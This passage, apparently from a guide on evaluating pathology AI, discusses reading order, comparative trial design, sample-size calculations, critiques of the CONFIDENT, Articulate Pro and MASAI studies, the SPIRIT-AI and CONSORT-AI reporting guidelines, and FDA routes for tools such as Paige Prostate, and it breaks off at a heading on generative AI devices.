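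If the pathologist can see the marks during the reading, the tool can direct attention to a small tumour that is easy to miss, but the pathologist may look closely at the marked areas and skim the rest. The 28 participants saw the image and the AI's estimate on the screen together, so their results are most relevant to this arrangement.

When the tool's mark appears only after the pathologist has recorded a diagnosis, the laboratory has both opinions and can count every change in diagnosis, for better or worse. This is the best arrangement for a pilot, although it saves no time on the first reading and every false alarm adds a second look.

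Recording a diagnosis before seeing the tool's output does not remove the tool's influence. In research on advice, people who have already made their own estimate typically move about 30% of the way towards someone else's. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a study in which family doctors judging cancer risk moved about 54% of the way towards the AI's estimate.

Whether the pathologist reads the sets before or after seeing the prostate tool's marks can change how many cancers are missed. Suppose a pathologist working alone finds 95 of 100 cancers and the tool finds 96. Suppose also that three of the four cancers the tool misses are among the five the pathologist misses, since both tend to overlook the smallest tumours. A pathologist who reads every set first and then accepts the tool's correct marks finds 97. One who sees the marks first and trusts every unmarked set finds at most 96. A difference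 of one cancer in 100 is far too small for a pilot to detect but would matter in a laboratory that diagnoses thousands of cancers.

Developers should therefore treat the order as part of the intended use and keep it the same from the pilot to the trial. A tool shown to be safe as a check after the pathologist's own reading may not be safe for deciding which sets to read quickly.

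## Running and reporting a comparative trial

To find out whether a tool benefits patients or the laboratory, researchers compare care with and without it, ideally assigning patients at random. Silent trials and pilots cannot show whether it has these benefits.

### Choosing the comparison and the outcome

For the hypothetical prostate tool, comparing pathologists who have it with pathologists who don't would be more useful than comparing the tool alone with pathologists, because a pathologist will still sign every report and an accurate tool does not always make its users more accurate. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4, a large language model, scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%.

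The comparison group should get the laboratory's ordinary care. Suppose the laboratory normally orders immunohistochemistry only for doubtful biopsies. If it stained every biopsy in the comparison group and only doubtful ones in the tool's group, the tool's group would use fewer stains even if the tool had no effect.

Researchers also choose a primary outcome, the result that determines the size of the trial and its main conclusion. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) uses a six-level scale of evidence that runs from technical performance and diagnostic accuracy, through changes in diagnosis and treatment, to patients' health and the effect on society. Trials in prostate pathology rarely measure patients' health, because that takes five to ten years of follow-up. Most use outcomes the laboratory can measure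 within weeks, such as the number of stain requests or the time to a report.

Fewer stain requests are an improvement only if the diagnoses are no worse. A pathologist who trusted every unmarked set would request fewer stains but miss more cancers. The trial therefore also needs a safety outcome, such as the share of cancers missed. The specialists who assess this outcome should not know which group a patient was in. As in a silent trial, they should also check a sample of the benign sets.

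### Superiority and non-inferiority

A superiority trial tests whether the new method is better than the old one, while a non-inferiority trial tests whether it is at most a set margin worse, with the margin chosen in advance. The prostate trial could test superiority for stain requests and non-inferiority for missed cancers.

The non-inferiority margin is the most harm the researchers would accept, so they need to justify it clinically. Suppose pathologists find 95% of cancers with or without the tool, and the researchers would accept a drop of up to three percentage points when the tool is used. To have an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority, they need about 830 patients with cancer in each group. In a laboratory where half the patients have cancer, that means 1,660 patients per group. With a margin of one point, they would need nine times as many.

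Failing to find a significant difference is weaker evidence than demonstrating non-inferiority. Browning and colleagues' Articulate Pro study compared reports from before and after three English hospitals introduced the Paige Prostate software. The mix of diagnoses did not change significantly at any hospital, and the paper treats the two periods as equivalent. But at the smallest hospital, the share of patients diagnosed with cancer or with a small group of suspicious glands rose from 66% to 77%. With only 236 patients, the data are compatible with anything from no change to a rise of about 22 percentage points.

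### What to randomise

Researchers can assign the tool by patient, pathologist, time period or hospital, or they can skip assignment and have the same person read each case with and without the tool.

| What the researchers assign | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each patient's set of slides | Groups differ only by chance, and the trial needs the fewest patients | Pathologists switch between two ways of working |
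| Pathologists | Each pathologist keeps one routine | A laboratory has few pathologists, and they differ |
| Weeks or fortnights | Staff find it simple | Staff may know which group the next patient will join |
| Hospitals, which start using the tool in random order (a stepped-wedge trial) | Every hospital gets the tool in the end | Researchers must separate the tool's effect from changes over time |
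| Nothing: one pathologist reads each set without the tool, then with it | Each patient serves as their own comparison | The design cannot measure time saved in ordinary work |

Randomising patients is usually best where the software can assign each set of slides as it is scanned. But using the tool may change how pathologists read without it. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who had started using AI routinely in colonoscopy. In examinations without AI, their detection of adenomas, growths that can become bowel cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study had no comparison group, so something else may have caused the fall. If pathologists lost skill in this way, they would read the comparison group's slides less well than pathologists who had never used the tool, and the trial would make the tool look better than it is.

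Alternating fortnights with and without the AI avoids constant switching, but the allocation is predictable. A pathologist who wants help with a difficult set of slides can hold it until the next AI fortnight begins. Randomising the order of the fortnights and announcing each one at the last moment reduces this problem.

Reading each case with and without AI suits questions about detection. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a mammography study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result and the AI acted as a third reader. This let the researchers compare double and triple reading in the same women, and triple reading was better.

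*Influence of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Gleason Grading and Prostate Cancer Detection* (2026) covered 130 consecutive prostate cases at two Dutch hospitals. Specialist pathologists graded each biopsy entry alone and then with Paige's software. The grade group, a scale from 1 to 5 of how aggressive the cancer looks, differed in 30 of the 182 entries with tumour (16.5%). Eleven of those changes were between groups 1 and 2, which can affect treatment. The reference standard was the pathologist's own unaided reading, so the study could show how often the software changed a grade but not whether the new grade was more accurate.

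### Working out the sample size

Suppose pathologists in the invented laboratory request immunohistochemistry for 40% of patients, and the developers expect the tool to reduce this to 30%. The usual formula for the number of patients in each group is:

patients per group = 7.84 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions, 0.4 and 0.3. The number 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, where 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive result at 5% and 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real effect of this size, at 80%. The result is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 353 patients in each group and 706 in all. A laboratory that receives 1,200 sets a year would need about seven months.

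The required sample size depends heavily on the assumptions. The three hospitals in Articulate Pro requested immunohistochemistry for 39%, 26% and 40% of patients before they had the software. If a laboratory started at 26% and the tool again cut requests by a quarter, to 19.5%, the trial would need about 650 patients per group. If scans fail, so that the tool returns no result for one set in 20 and pathologists treat those sets as usual, the rate in the tool's group will be 30.5% instead of 30%, and the trial will need 393 patients per group.

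The formula also assumes that patients are independent of one another. If the researchers randomise groups of patients, such as everyone whose slides arrive in the same fortnight, patients within a group will tend to resemble one another because they share staff and stain batches. The intracluster correlation measures this resemblance. It is the share of the total variation that lies between groups, so it is 0 if patients in one group are no more alike than any others. The researchers multiply the number of patients by the design effect:

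design effect = 1 + (patients in each group − 1) × intracluster correlation

With 50 patients in each fortnight and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. Each arm therefore needs about 1,220 patients instead of 353, which takes 25 fortnights. The laboratory would need 50 fortnights for both arms, nearly two years.

Randomising six pathologists, three to each arm, would be worse. At the same correlation, three pathologists cannot supply more information than 60 independent patients (3 ÷ 0.05), however many sets they read, so this trial could not reach 80% power at any length. The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and the true value for fortnights may well be lower if the same pathologists work in both arms. The researchers could estimate it from the laboratory's past records.

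None of these numbers would be enough to show that pathologists miss no more cancers with the tool than without it. That would take 1,660 patients per group, even without clustering. Researchers whose trial is only large enough to measure stain requests should state this limit and should not present a similar number of missed cancers in each group as proof of safety.

### When the software changes during the trial

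The simplest policy is to use one version and one cut-off for the whole trial. If the manufacturer must issue a security fix, the researchers can run the old and new versions on the same stored slides and check that the marks are identical.

If a serious fault forces a change that alters the output, the researchers should record the date, give results for each version, and compare each version only with patients from the same period. If the change came halfway through the prostate trial, each version would have about 177 patients in each group, and the trial would have only about 50% power to detect a fall from 40% to 30% with either version.

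A trial that tests a single version of an AI program may report its results after that version has been replaced. MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of AI in mammography, used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on past examinations. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For cancers that appeared between screenings, the figures were almost the same (44.5% and 45.0%). Comparing versions on stored images is a reasonable way to apply a trial's result to a new version, as long as clinicians use both versions in the same way.

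### What SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI require

SPIRIT is the reporting guideline for a trial's protocol, the plan researchers write beforehand, and CONSORT is the guideline for its results. Both have had AI extensions since 2020. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) sets out the 15 items of SPIRIT-AI, and CONSORT-AI has 14. The same project produced both extensions, using a survey of 103 people and a meeting of 31, where an item needed 80% of the votes to be included.

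| What authors must state | SPIRIT-AI | CONSORT-AI | Nearest item in CONSORT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the trial involves AI, the type of model and its intended use | 1 (i), (ii) | 1a,b (i), (ii) | 1a, 1b |
| Where the tool fits into care, and who uses it | 6a (i) | 2a (i) | 6 |
| Existing evidence for the tool | 6a (ii) | None | 6 |
| What each site needs in order to run it | 9 | 4b | 11 |
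| Which patients and which images qualify | 10 (i), (ii) | 4a (i), (ii) | 12a |
| The version, how staff obtain and select images, what happens to poor ones, what users must do and know, the output, and its role in decisions | 11a (i) to (vi) | 5 (i) to (vi) | 13 |
| How the researchers look for and analyse the tool's errors | 22 | 19 | 15, 27 |
| Whether others can get access to the tool or its code | 29 | 25 | 4 |

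The separate criteria for patients and images matter in pathology because a patient can qualify for the trial while their scan is too blurred for the tool. If staff check the scans before randomisation, these patients enter neither group. If staff check later and drop patients only from the tool's group, that group loses some of its hardest cases while the comparison group keeps them. CONSORT-AI treats a later removal as an exclusion from the analysis, so the diagram of patient numbers should show it.

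The standard checklists have changed since the AI extensions appeared. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) replaced CONSORT 2010 with a 30-item list, and the *SPIRIT 2025 statement* replaced SPIRIT 2013 with a 34-item list. Authors should no longer use either old version, but SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI still follow the old numbering. For example, CONSORT-AI's six items on how the tool works are under item 5, which corresponds to item 13 in CONSORT 2025.

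No revised version of either AI extension appears to have been published. Hopewell and colleagues expect extensions to be updated to match the 2025 guidelines later, and advise authors to use the existing ones until then. A team planning the prostate trial now should therefore complete SPIRIT 2025 and add the 15 SPIRIT-AI items. When it publishes the results, it should complete CONSORT 2025 and add the 14 CONSORT-AI items. The people who maintain the two guidelines also want fewer extensions, because having so many confuses authors. But the EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for clinical trials* includes new extensions of both guidelines for non-inferiority and equivalence trials, which would suit the safety half of the prostate trial.

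The 2025 lists also improve on the AI items in some areas. CONSORT 2025 has new items on which sites and staff were eligible to deliver the treatment and on how they actually delivered it. In the prostate trial, the item on delivery would cover how often pathologists opened the tool's output, which the older list did not clearly require.

SPIRIT-Path, published in 2021, is another extension of SPIRIT 2013. It is for any trial that relies on cellular or molecular pathology, with or without AI, such as a drug trial that selects patients by a tissue test. It covers the laboratory's part of the trial, including how staff collect and process tissue and who examines it. SPIRIT-AI has an item on how researchers acquire the input data, but it was written for all medical AI and does not mention fixatives or stains. The protocol for the prostate trial would therefore benefit from both.

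### The CONFIDENT trials

Researchers at University Medical Center Utrecht ran two trials of AI in routine pathology, and both measured the use of immunohistochemistry. One of them, CONFIDENT-B, studied sentinel lymph nodes, the first nodes that breast cancer is likely to reach. Pathologists in this laboratory look for cancer on ordinary stained slides and order immunohistochemistry whenever they find none. The researchers assigned specimens to reading with or without an AI program in alternating two-week periods, giving 100 specimens with AI and 90 without (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024, *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*).

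The primary outcome was the use of immunohistochemistry among specimens that turned out to contain cancer. Pathologists used it for 10 of 25 such specimens with AI (40%) and 15 of 34 without AI (44%). The unadjusted relative risk was 0.91 (confidence interval 0.47 to 1.65), which shows no clear effect. The published result is an adjusted relative risk of 0.68 (0.35 to 0.88).

The researchers adjusted for the size of the tumour deposits because large deposits are easier to see, and the comparison group had 13 of them while the AI group had 4. They had considered a difference in case mix highly unlikely, and they had not randomised specimens one by one because the pathologists thought it impractical to keep switching. The adjusted result may be right, but it depends on a statistical model fitted to 59 specimens, and the researchers acknowledge that their sample-size calculation was optimistic.

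The primary outcome also leaves out most of the stains. The protocol required immunohistochemistry for every specimen without visible cancer, and 75% of the AI group had no cancer, compared with 62% of the comparison group. If the laboratory followed the protocol, it stained 85 of the 100 AI specimens and 71 of the 90 comparison specimens, which would give the AI group a higher overall staining rate.

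The claim that AI improved sensitivity by up to 30% refers to deposits smaller than 2 mm, of which pathologists found 8 of 10 with AI and 7 of 14 without. Chance could easily produce a difference of this size. The program had outlined one of the two small deposits missed with AI, but in the colours for lower suspicion, and the pathologist overlooked it. This is understandable, because each slide had about seven outlines in the lowest category. Pathologists took less time with AI (3 minutes 41 seconds against 6 minutes 4 seconds), but this was based on 27 stopwatch readings, 23 of them of one pathologist.

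CONFIDENT-P tested Paige Prostate Detect on prostate biopsies from 82 patients, 64 of whom had cancer. Its protocol, *The CONFIDENT-P trial*, describes the allocation by alternating periods as "pseudo-randomized". Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, report a relative risk of 0.55 (0.39 to 0.72) for immunohistochemistry use per patient with detected cancer. This is a large effect for such a small trial, but the two groups differed in more than the software. Pathologists without AI read the ordinary slides and the immunohistochemistry together, while those with AI read the ordinary slides first and ordered the extra stain when they needed it or saw no cancer. Pathologists without AI would probably also have used less immunohistochemistry if they had been allowed to wait. A third group,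 reading without AI but ordering stains only when needed, would have separated the effect of the software from the effect of waiting.

In CONFIDENT-P, the median reading time per slide was 139 seconds with the AI and 112 seconds without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The ISRCTN trial registry lists Paige as a funder of the CONFIDENT trials.

Both trials followed SPIRIT-AI, which shows how little a reporting guideline can do about a trial's design or size.

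### Articulate Pro

Articulate Pro is the largest of these studies. It ran for about two years from June 2022 in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol, and included 1,613 cases, 1,049 of which pathologists reported with AI. The hospitals first reported 564 cases as usual. After a short pilot, pathologists at two hospitals recorded a diagnosis for each of 386 patients, then looked at the software's output and settled any disagreement. In the last phase, pathologists at all three hospitals reported 604 cases and could consult the software whenever they liked.

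In the phase where the software came second, it led to a changed diagnosis or grade for 21 of the 386 patients (5.4%). A local panel judged that five of these changes (1.3% of patients) could have affected treatment. With so few events, the true share could be between about 0.6% and 3%.

It is unclear how much of this came from the software's judgement. When the software and the first pathologist disagreed, as they did for more than a third of patients, the case went for more stains or to a second pathologist. Of the 19 grades that changed, nine ended up matching the software's grade and ten matched neither the software's nor the first pathologist's. The software was therefore useful partly because it prompted second opinions, and second opinions on cases chosen in some other way might also have changed some grades.

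The study compared the first and last phases to measure the effect on the laboratory.

| Hospital | Cases with immunohistochemistry, before | With AI | Change in time from receipt to report, adjusted for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 118 of 303 (39%) | 81 of 336 (24%) | 30 hours shorter (19.5 to 40.7) |
| B | 35 of 136 (26%) | 22 of 157 (14%) | 6 hours longer, not significant |
| C | 50 of 125 (40%) | 23 of 111 (21%) | 29 hours shorter, not significant |

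The fall in stain requests is the most convincing result, because it occurred at all three hospitals and remained after the researchers adjusted for the mix of diagnoses. It also went against the pathologists' expectations, as only one of eight agreed in the final survey that AI might reduce requests.

But the last phase had no comparison group, so anything else that changed over the two years could have contributed. At hospital C, two of the four pathologists in the last phase had not taken part in the first. Pathologists at every hospital had also had months of extra training, discussion and feedback on their prostate reporting, which might have made them more confident without the software. Reporting times are another reason for caution, because they did not improve at hospital B, which reported every case twice to a fixed timetable.

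The study cannot show whether the pathologists missed fewer cancers. Its reference standard was the final report, which the pathologist wrote after seeing the software's output, and no independent panel checked it. The study also included only cases that the software could read. The researchers excluded just 47 of 1,660 cases, only 14 of them because of the AI platform, but they did not systematically record technical failures. Paige helped design the study and write the paper but took no part in the analysis.

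The paper estimates that faster reporting could save patients in the United Kingdom 100,000 days of waiting a year. This assumes that every hospital would save a day, but only one of the three clearly did. The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* makes the narrower claim that reports were quicker at "some centres".

### MASAI: a large randomised trial

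Mammography has the kind of trial that pathology lacks. In MASAI, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to AI-supported reading or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every examination. The AI scored each examination for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI-supported reading reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

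Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, according to Sánchez's account of the trial. A higher detection rate is hard to interpret alone, because screening also finds cancers that would never have caused harm. The trial's primary outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening and the next one. These include cancers that screening missed, and they tend to be more aggressive.

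In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 among 52,872 in the other group (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set a margin of 20%, so the upper limit had to be below 1.20, and AI-supported screening narrowly passed. The data are consistent with anything from a 35% reduction in interval cancers to an 18% increase.

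The trial did not establish a reduction in missed cancers, although Lund University's headline mentions one. The result is still important because reading in the AI group took little more than half the usual work. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so detecting more cancers did not bring more false alarms.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but it rises with every extra cancer found, including harmless ones. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers may be ones that the next screening would have found, caught earlier when they are easier to treat. Others may be harmless, and finding those is overdiagnosis. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

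Interval cancers are rare: there were only 175 in a trial of 106,000 women. Cancers that pathologists overlook in prostate biopsies are probably more common, but they are harder to count because a patient with a benign report may not have another biopsy for years.

### What the trial registers contain

In May 2019, the SPIRIT-AI group searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American registry, and found 316 AI trials, seven with published results. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, used a broader search of the same registry and found 8,532 by the end of April 2026. Only 30.5% of these were randomised. About three in five could not show an effect on care, because 38% were validating a tool on past data and 21% were silent evaluations. The median study planned or enrolled 193 participants, far fewer than the 706 that the prostate trial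 would need for stain requests alone.

Rokach used language models to identify the trials and sort them by stage, with a manual check of doubtful cases, so the shares are approximate. The analysis relied on ClinicalTrials.gov, so it would have missed any trial registered only with ISRCTN, the registry that lists CONFIDENT-B and Articulate Pro. Research groups in China have registered multicentre randomised trials of pathology AI, which could fill the main gap in the field if the groups finish and publish them.

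### Whether every tool needs a randomised trial

The main argument for randomising is that other designs have repeatedly produced results that are difficult to interpret. CONFIDENT-B alternated between its arms each fortnight, and the groups had very different cancers. In Articulate Pro, nobody can separate the software's effect from two years of other changes. Researchers can correct for differences they have measured, but randomisation also balances unmeasured ones, apart from differences due to chance. Randomised trials also test the assumption that an accurate tool must help, which the GPT-4 trial contradicted. MASAI and the trials of AI in colonoscopy show that randomised trials are possible in busy services. One colonoscopy trial, with 685 patients, found adenomas in 54.8% of patients examined with AI and 40.4% of those examined without it.

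One argument against requiring a trial of every tool is the time it takes. MASAI started in 2021 and reported its main result in 2026, on a version of the software that already had a successor. A large trial of every pathology tool after every update is not realistic. A randomised trial also removes bias only in the places where it runs. In Articulate Pro, reports were 30 hours faster at one hospital after the software was introduced, but no faster at another using the same software, so even a perfect trial at either hospital would have misled the other. Observational studies can cover whole programmes. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* studied AI as German screening centres used it, though without randomisation the women whose mammograms were read with and without AI may have differed.

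The case for a randomised trial is strongest when the tool replaces something that protects patients. MASAI removed the second radiologist from most examinations, which would have been hard to justify without a randomised trial. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues propose a similar change in breast cancer, which is to stop using immunohistochemistry on nodes that look clear to a pathologist with AI, except in patients who had drug treatment before surgery. Their evidence is that the program alone found 23 of 24 small deposits, and that the one it missed was in damaged tissue where nobody could have seen it. But with only 24 deposits, the program's true miss rate could be as high as 21%, so the proposal needs a much larger trial with a non-inferiority margin for missed cancers.

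The same test applies to the prostate tool. If pathologists read every slide as usual and see the tool's marks afterwards, the main risks are extra work and misdiagnosis from false alarms, so a study in which each pathologist reads the same sets with and without the tool may be enough. If the marks decide which sets they read quickly, the laboratory should ask for a randomised trial. A laboratory that already plans to install the tool could contribute to such a trial cheaply by switching it on for randomly chosen patients during the first months.

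## Obtaining authorisation from regulators

A company can sell a pathology tool without running a trial like MASAI. Since 2021, regulators have authorised several slide-reading cancer tools based on evidence from archived slides, largely because regulators consider a narrower question than the one a trial is designed to answer.

### What a regulator has to decide

A regulator decides whether a device is safe and effective for its intended use. In practice, this means weighing the likely benefits against the likely harms when the stated users apply it to the stated task. The regulator does not consider price, and the device need not be better than its rivals. By contrast, a journal editor judges whether a study supports its conclusions, and a laboratory director judges whether a tool works on the laboratory's own slides and is worth its price. Unlike an editor, a regulator can read the company's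 confidential test reports, refuse authorisation, or restrict the label to one scanner.

Because regulators authorise software for an intended use, the same software can need very different evidence for different uses. If the hypothetical prostate tool shows its mark only after the pathologist has recorded a diagnosis, the company mainly has to show that pathologists do better with the marks than without them. If the company wanted laboratories to leave unmarked sets unread, a regulator would probably want a large prospective study first.

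US law also requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to ask for the least burdensome evidence needed for its decision. The agency acknowledges a weakness in this approach. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA believes that companies test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device behaves in changing conditions.

### The three American routes

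The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines the route to authorisation. Most moderate-risk devices use the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness.

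A new type of device has no predicate. If its risk is low or moderate, the company can submit a De Novo request, and the FDA reviews the evidence without comparing the device to an earlier one. When the agency grants the request, it creates a new category with "special controls", requirements that every later device of that type must meet. Other companies can then use the 510(k) process with the first device as their predicate.

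Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices. The company has to demonstrate safety and effectiveness with evidence on its own device, usually from clinical studies. Tests used to decide whether a patient receives a particular cancer drug often take this route. The FDA also used it to approve IsoPSA, an algorithm-based test to help detect prostate cancer, in November 2025 (FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data*).

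*AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, counts 51 AI devices that the FDA had authorised in pathology and related fields by late April 2026. Of these, 41 went through the 510(k) process, seven through premarket approval and three through De Novo. Only seven of the 51 read whole-slide images. None of those seven went through premarket approval, and four were older programs from 2004 to 2009 that score antibody stains. By contrast, the FDA cleared about 90 AI devices for cardiology in 2025 alone. Innolitics attributes the gap partly to the many laboratories that still use glass slides, and partly to how the FDA reviews slide-reading software. The agency treats the software as part of a laboratory test, so reviewers also consider the stain, the scanner and the preparation of the tissue.

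### Paige Prostate

In September 2021 Paige Prostate became the first AI software with FDA authorisation to point out possible cancer on prostate biopsy slides. No similar device was already legally marketed to serve as its predicate, so Paige made a De Novo request.

The software is authorised for use only after the pathologist has read the whole slide and decided on a diagnosis, or decided to wait for more information. It then labels the slide as suspicious or not and, if the slide is suspicious, marks the one point most likely to be cancer. It doesn't grade or measure tumours. The authorisation covers one model of scanner, made by Philips, and one viewing program.

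The FDA published its reasoning in a decision summary, which Innolitics' *Paige Prostate* reproduces. Paige trained the software on 33,543 slide images from one American centre, then tested it on its own on slides from 728 other patients. Sensitivity was 94.5% (294 of 311 cancers) and specificity was 94.0% (392 of 417 benign slides). Eight of the 17 misses were slides that the software correctly labelled as cancer but that counted as misses because it marked the wrong place. Specificity was 96.7% on slides from the home centre but 91.9% on slides from 217 other sites, and the summary attributes the false alarms to blur, pen marks and other flaws.

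Paige also checked whether the software's answer changed when staff rescanned the same slide. With three scanners, the software was right every time for all 35 cancer slides but for only 30 of the 36 benign ones.

The main evidence was a study of 16 pathologists, two of them specialists in prostate and urinary tract cancers. Each read 527 slides, each from a different patient (171 with cancer and 356 benign), without the software, and then read each slide again immediately with its output on the screen. They could answer "cancer", "no cancer" or "defer", which meant asking for more stains or another opinion. A deferral counted as a positive answer.

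| Average of 16 pathologists | Without the software | With the software | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 89.5% | 96.8% | 7.3 points (3.9 to 11.4) |
| Specificity | 88.4% | 89.5% | 1.1 points (−0.7 to 3.4) |

The gain in sensitivity varied widely. One generalist improved from 73.1% to 97.1%, while one specialist improved by only 0.6 points. The gain also depended on counting deferrals. Outright diagnoses of cancer rose by 4.6 points, from 75.6% to 80.2% of the cancer slides, and extra deferrals added the other 2.8 points. The extra deferrals are still useful, since in a real laboratory they lead to further tests that would probably reveal the cancer.

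The study design probably exaggerated the software's benefit. Nobody read the slides a second time without the software, so some of the improvement may have come from looking twice. About half the cancer slides had tumours of 0.5 mm or less, a far higher proportion than a laboratory would normally see. Pathologists could not order immunohistochemistry, which would have caught some of their misses.

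The FDA wrote in its summary that the benefit in practice would probably be "substantially lower than 7.3%" per patient, because a patient has many biopsies and often has cancer in several. For example, if pathologists miss 10.5% of cancer slides and their misses are independent, they will miss the cancer on all three slides from a patient with three affected biopsies only about 0.1% of the time. The software can help that patient very little, but it could help a patient with a single tiny tumour a great deal. The agency also said in its press release that the study did not evaluate the effect on patients' final diagnoses (FDA).

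The journal article *Clinical validation of artificial intelligence augmented pathology diagnosis* appears to describe the same study with 18 pathologists and 610 slides. The FDA's account also began with 610 slides, but its analysis left out 83 because they came from patients who already had a slide in the set, so the figures in the two accounts are likely to differ slightly.

The special controls that came with the authorisation apply to every later tool of this type. The company must train on slides with varied fixation and processing, repeat scans on several scanners, and compare intended users' performance with and without the software. It must also state on the label when the tool may fail. The controls do not require a randomised trial or patient follow-up.

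The company making the hypothetical tool could probably use Paige Prostate as a predicate if the tool showed its mark after the pathologist had read the slides. If the tool sorted patients' slide sets before anyone had read them, the FDA might treat this as a new intended use, in which case the company would need to submit a De Novo request.

### Pathology tools authorised in 2025 and 2026

Three slide-reading cancer tools have followed, and all of them relied on archived slides.

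| Tool | Route and date | What it reports | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galen Second Read (Ibex) | 510(k), January 2025 | Prostate biopsies that may contain a missed cancer | Past biopsies and their routine diagnoses |
| ArteraAI Prostate | De Novo, July 2025 | Ten-year risks of distant spread and of death from prostate cancer | 886 patients at three US sites, with follow-up |
| ArteraAI Breast | 510(k), May 2026 | Five- and ten-year risks of distant spread | 1,271 patients at three US sites, with follow-up |

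Galen Second Read used Paige Prostate as its predicate. Ibex announced the clearance under the name Ibex Prostate Detect. *FDA clears Ibex Prostate Detect* (CAP Today, 2025) reports that the tool found a 13% rate of missed cancers in a group of consecutive cases, which is evidence that it can find cancers pathologists overlook. Its benefit in daily use would depend on how often pathologists act on its alerts.

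ArteraAI Prostate estimates how dangerous a prostate cancer is after a pathologist has diagnosed it. Artera trained it on slides from patients in earlier clinical trials, using whether their cancer had spread or killed them as the reference standard. In the study of 886 patients, the estimated ten-year risk of distant spread was 3.3% in the low-risk group and 28.1% in the high-risk group. In its decision summary, the FDA warns that only 72 of the patients were African American. Their estimated risk in the low-risk group was 9.0%, compared with 2.9% for other patients, so "low risk" may mean something different for them. The authorised use covers only the risks of spread and death, although Innolitics describes the product as predicting who will benefit from hormone treatment.

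ArteraAI Breast then used ArteraAI Prostate as its predicate, although the two tools are for different cancers. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record dates the decision to 4 May 2026. A blog post, Discoveries in Health Policy's *Major News* (2026), presents the results in a ChatGPT summary of the FDA's review, so readers should check the figures against the review itself. The summary gives a ten-year risk of 2.8% in the low-risk group and 16.6% in the high-risk group, with 81% of the patients from one site. The tool also uses the patient's age, tumour size and whether cancer has reached the lymph nodes. Because all three already predict spread, these results can't show how much the image adds.

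The FDA has also cleared software that handles slides without diagnosing them. In August 2026 it cleared Proscia's Concentriq AP-Dx, a platform on which pathologists read slides (Imaging Technology News' *Proscia Gets FDA Clearance for Concentriq AP-Dx* (2026)). That month, Leica announced the first cleared AI program for checking the quality of slide images, which looks for faults such as air bubbles, pen marks and blur (Imaging Technology News (2026)). Such a program could catch some of the scans that the invented tool failed to process in its silent trial, but it would not check whether the tool's marks are right.

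### Planning changes in advance

A company that makes a significant change to an authorised device normally needs a new submission. For AI software, this could mean a fresh review for every new scanner or retrained version. A predetermined change control plan avoids some of these reviews. In it, the company describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each change must pass, and the risks involved. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the company can make those changes later without a new submission.

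According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for them. In pathology, the plans mostly cover equipment. Artera's plans let it add scanners that the FDA has already cleared, but not retrain the model or change the cut-off. PathAI's plan for its viewing platform covers new displays, scanners, file formats and browsers (MLO's *PathAI receives FDA clearance for AISight Dx platform for primary diagnosis*).

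The pass marks determine how much protection a plan gives. The makers of the invented tool could promise to rescan the slides of their 200 test patients on any new scanner, and to add the scanner only if the tool lost at most one correct mark and gained at most three false alarms. If a scanner produced ten extra false alarms, the company would have to fix the problem or leave that scanner off the label. A plan that required only "comparable performance" would let the company decide whether its own result was good enough.

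The FDA's broader guidance on AI devices, published in January 2025, is still a draft. It covers the evidence for a marketing submission and the management of a device over its whole life. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the final version was among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. Companies can use the draft to see what reviewers are likely to ask for, but it does not bind them or the agency.

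### Generative AI devices

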